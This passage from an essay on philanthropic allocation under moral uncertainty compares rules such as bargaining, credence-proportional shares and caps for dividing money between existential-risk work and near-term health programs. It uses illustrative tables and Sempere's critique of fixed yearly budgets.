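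Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop this approach and name Moskovitz and Tuna as donors who appear to divide their giving in proportion to their credences. They also show why trade between theories matters. Suppose Jane is torn between a theory that favors creating more happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If she gives half her money to a fertility program and half to a contraception program, their effects cancel out. Malaria nets have some value under both theories, so the theories' representatives would agree to give everything to nets.

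AI safety and bednets don't cancel out like this, so most of the money would probably stay in its original shares. A joint project could still be better for both sides. Suppose spending the whole budget on biosecurity would do 80% as much good as spending it all on AI by longtermist standards, and 80% as much as spending it all on bednets by near-termist standards. With constant returns, both sides would prefer biosecurity to an even split, which achieves only 50% by each side's standards. On Karnofsky's curve, an even split achieves about 81%, so both would prefer the split.

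The table shows how these rules divide the money for a donor with 60% credence in longtermism. The last column assumes that AI gets 84% of the existential risk money, its share of Coefficient Giving's combined AI and biosecurity commitments in 2025.

| Rule | Existential risk | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Most at stake | nearly 100% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 84% |
| Fairness agreement above, if the risk is high | 73% | 62% |
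| Nash bargaining, with a lottery if talks fail | 61% | 51% |
| Credence or property rights, before any trade | 60% | 51% |
| Nash bargaining, with no spending if talks fail | 50% | 42% |

Several of these rules support a share near the one that Open Philanthropy expected in 2018. This is weak evidence for that share, since most of the rules start from credences or equal claims. Critics object that a theory of moral uncertainty should explain why resources should be divided by credence, not assume it. In *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), Michael Plant reports that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to the leading alternative, though their published version left the comparison open.

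### What a cap costs

A funder can estimate the good lost to a cap by calculating how much of each worldview's maximum remains. On Karnofsky's curve, spending a share *s* of the budget does *s*^0.301 of the good that spending all of it would do. The last column uses the flatter curve for GiveWell's recommendations.

| Existential risk share | Long-term value kept | Near-term value kept | Near-term value kept, flatter curve |
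|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 97% | 94% |
| 40% | 76% | 86% | 73% |
| 50% | 81% | 81% | 65% |
| 60% | 86% | 76% | 56% |
| 90% | 97% | 50% | 24% |

On Karnofsky's curve, capping the longtermist's share at 60% looks like a good bargain, because the longtermist gives up 14% of the possible value and the near-termist gets 76% instead of nothing. If returns are constant, the longtermist gives up 40%. The shape of the curve may therefore matter more to the case for a hedge than the exact rule for setting shares.

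A loss that is small as a percentage can also be large in absolute terms. Suppose a funder has $20 billion, enough to remove one basis point of existential risk through pandemic research at a constant price. Capping that research at 60% of the budget leaves $8 billion for bednets, which save two million lives at $4,000 each. The cap also gives up 0.4 basis points of risk reduction, which in expectation would save 320,000 present lives and, if 100 trillion people are still to come, four billion future ones. If returns fall along Karnofsky's curve instead, the loss is about 114,000 present lives and 1.4 billion future ones. A near-termist would think saving two million people with bednets well worth either loss, while a longtermist would think both losses far too large.

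Wiblin noted that diminishing returns might make people on both sides reluctant to gamble with their shares. On Karnofsky's curve, a quarter of the budget achieves 66% of what the whole budget could, so someone with a quarter should risk it all for complete control only if their chance of winning is above 66%. Cotra agreed that this makes sense within a worldview, but denied that diminishing returns would lead a longtermist to fund present needs instead of saving the money.

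### Trading between fixed budgets

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, the programmer and forecaster Nuño Sempere considers a funder that gives each cause the same amount every year, even though the opportunities change. He objects that these fixed budgets lead to conflicting exchange rates, which are a problem even if worldviews have no common scale.

Suppose a dollar buys 10 units of good A or 2 units of good B this year, and 5 units of A or 3 of B next year. If the funder moves a dollar from B to A this year, it gains 10 of A and loses 2 of B. If it moves a dollar back next year, it loses 5 of A and gains 3 of B. Altogether it gains 5 of A and 1 of B, so it doesn't have to decide how much A is worth compared with B.

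The two moves amount to a loan. A's managers borrow a dollar from B this year, when A has the better opportunities, and repay it next year, when B does. If the managers of each budget could save and borrow freely, they would shift spending toward their best years, and most inconsistencies of this kind would disappear.

The objection is therefore much stronger against fixed yearly budgets than against permanent shares of a fortune. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan gave each bucket its own standard for spending now or saving. Sempere cites the lack of a single benchmark as a sign of the flaw, but acknowledges that the funder's real system is probably more sophisticated than the one he criticizes. Loans can't fully solve the problem either, because nobody knows next year's opportunities for certain and a budget with an exceptional year may need more than it can repay.

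The obvious remedy is to let managers trade, and they could also agree on a lasting exchange rate. Sempere has reservations about both. Negotiated rates can be arbitrary, so he thinks a funder would probably do better to ask directly how much it values each kind of good. One reply is that a person can be torn between competing values, with no settled ones to discover, in which case bargaining may describe how that person would decide after careful thought.

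Trades also require estimates of what the next dollar would achieve, and Sempere describes these as very rudimentary for speculative longtermist work. Better estimates might cost more than the gains they make possible, though he guesses they would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions. Frequent trades would also make budgets less stable. Open Philanthropy preferred fairly stable budgets because they help staff plan and build relationships with grantees over many years.

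A funder that fixed these problems could still keep a cap, because Sempere's argument requires only that the funder's exchange rates be consistent. On Karnofsky's curve, a 60/40 split is consistent if the funder values existential risk work 1.3 times as much as health work at equal spending. A longtermist would object to the 1.3, but the funder could keep it without being inconsistent.
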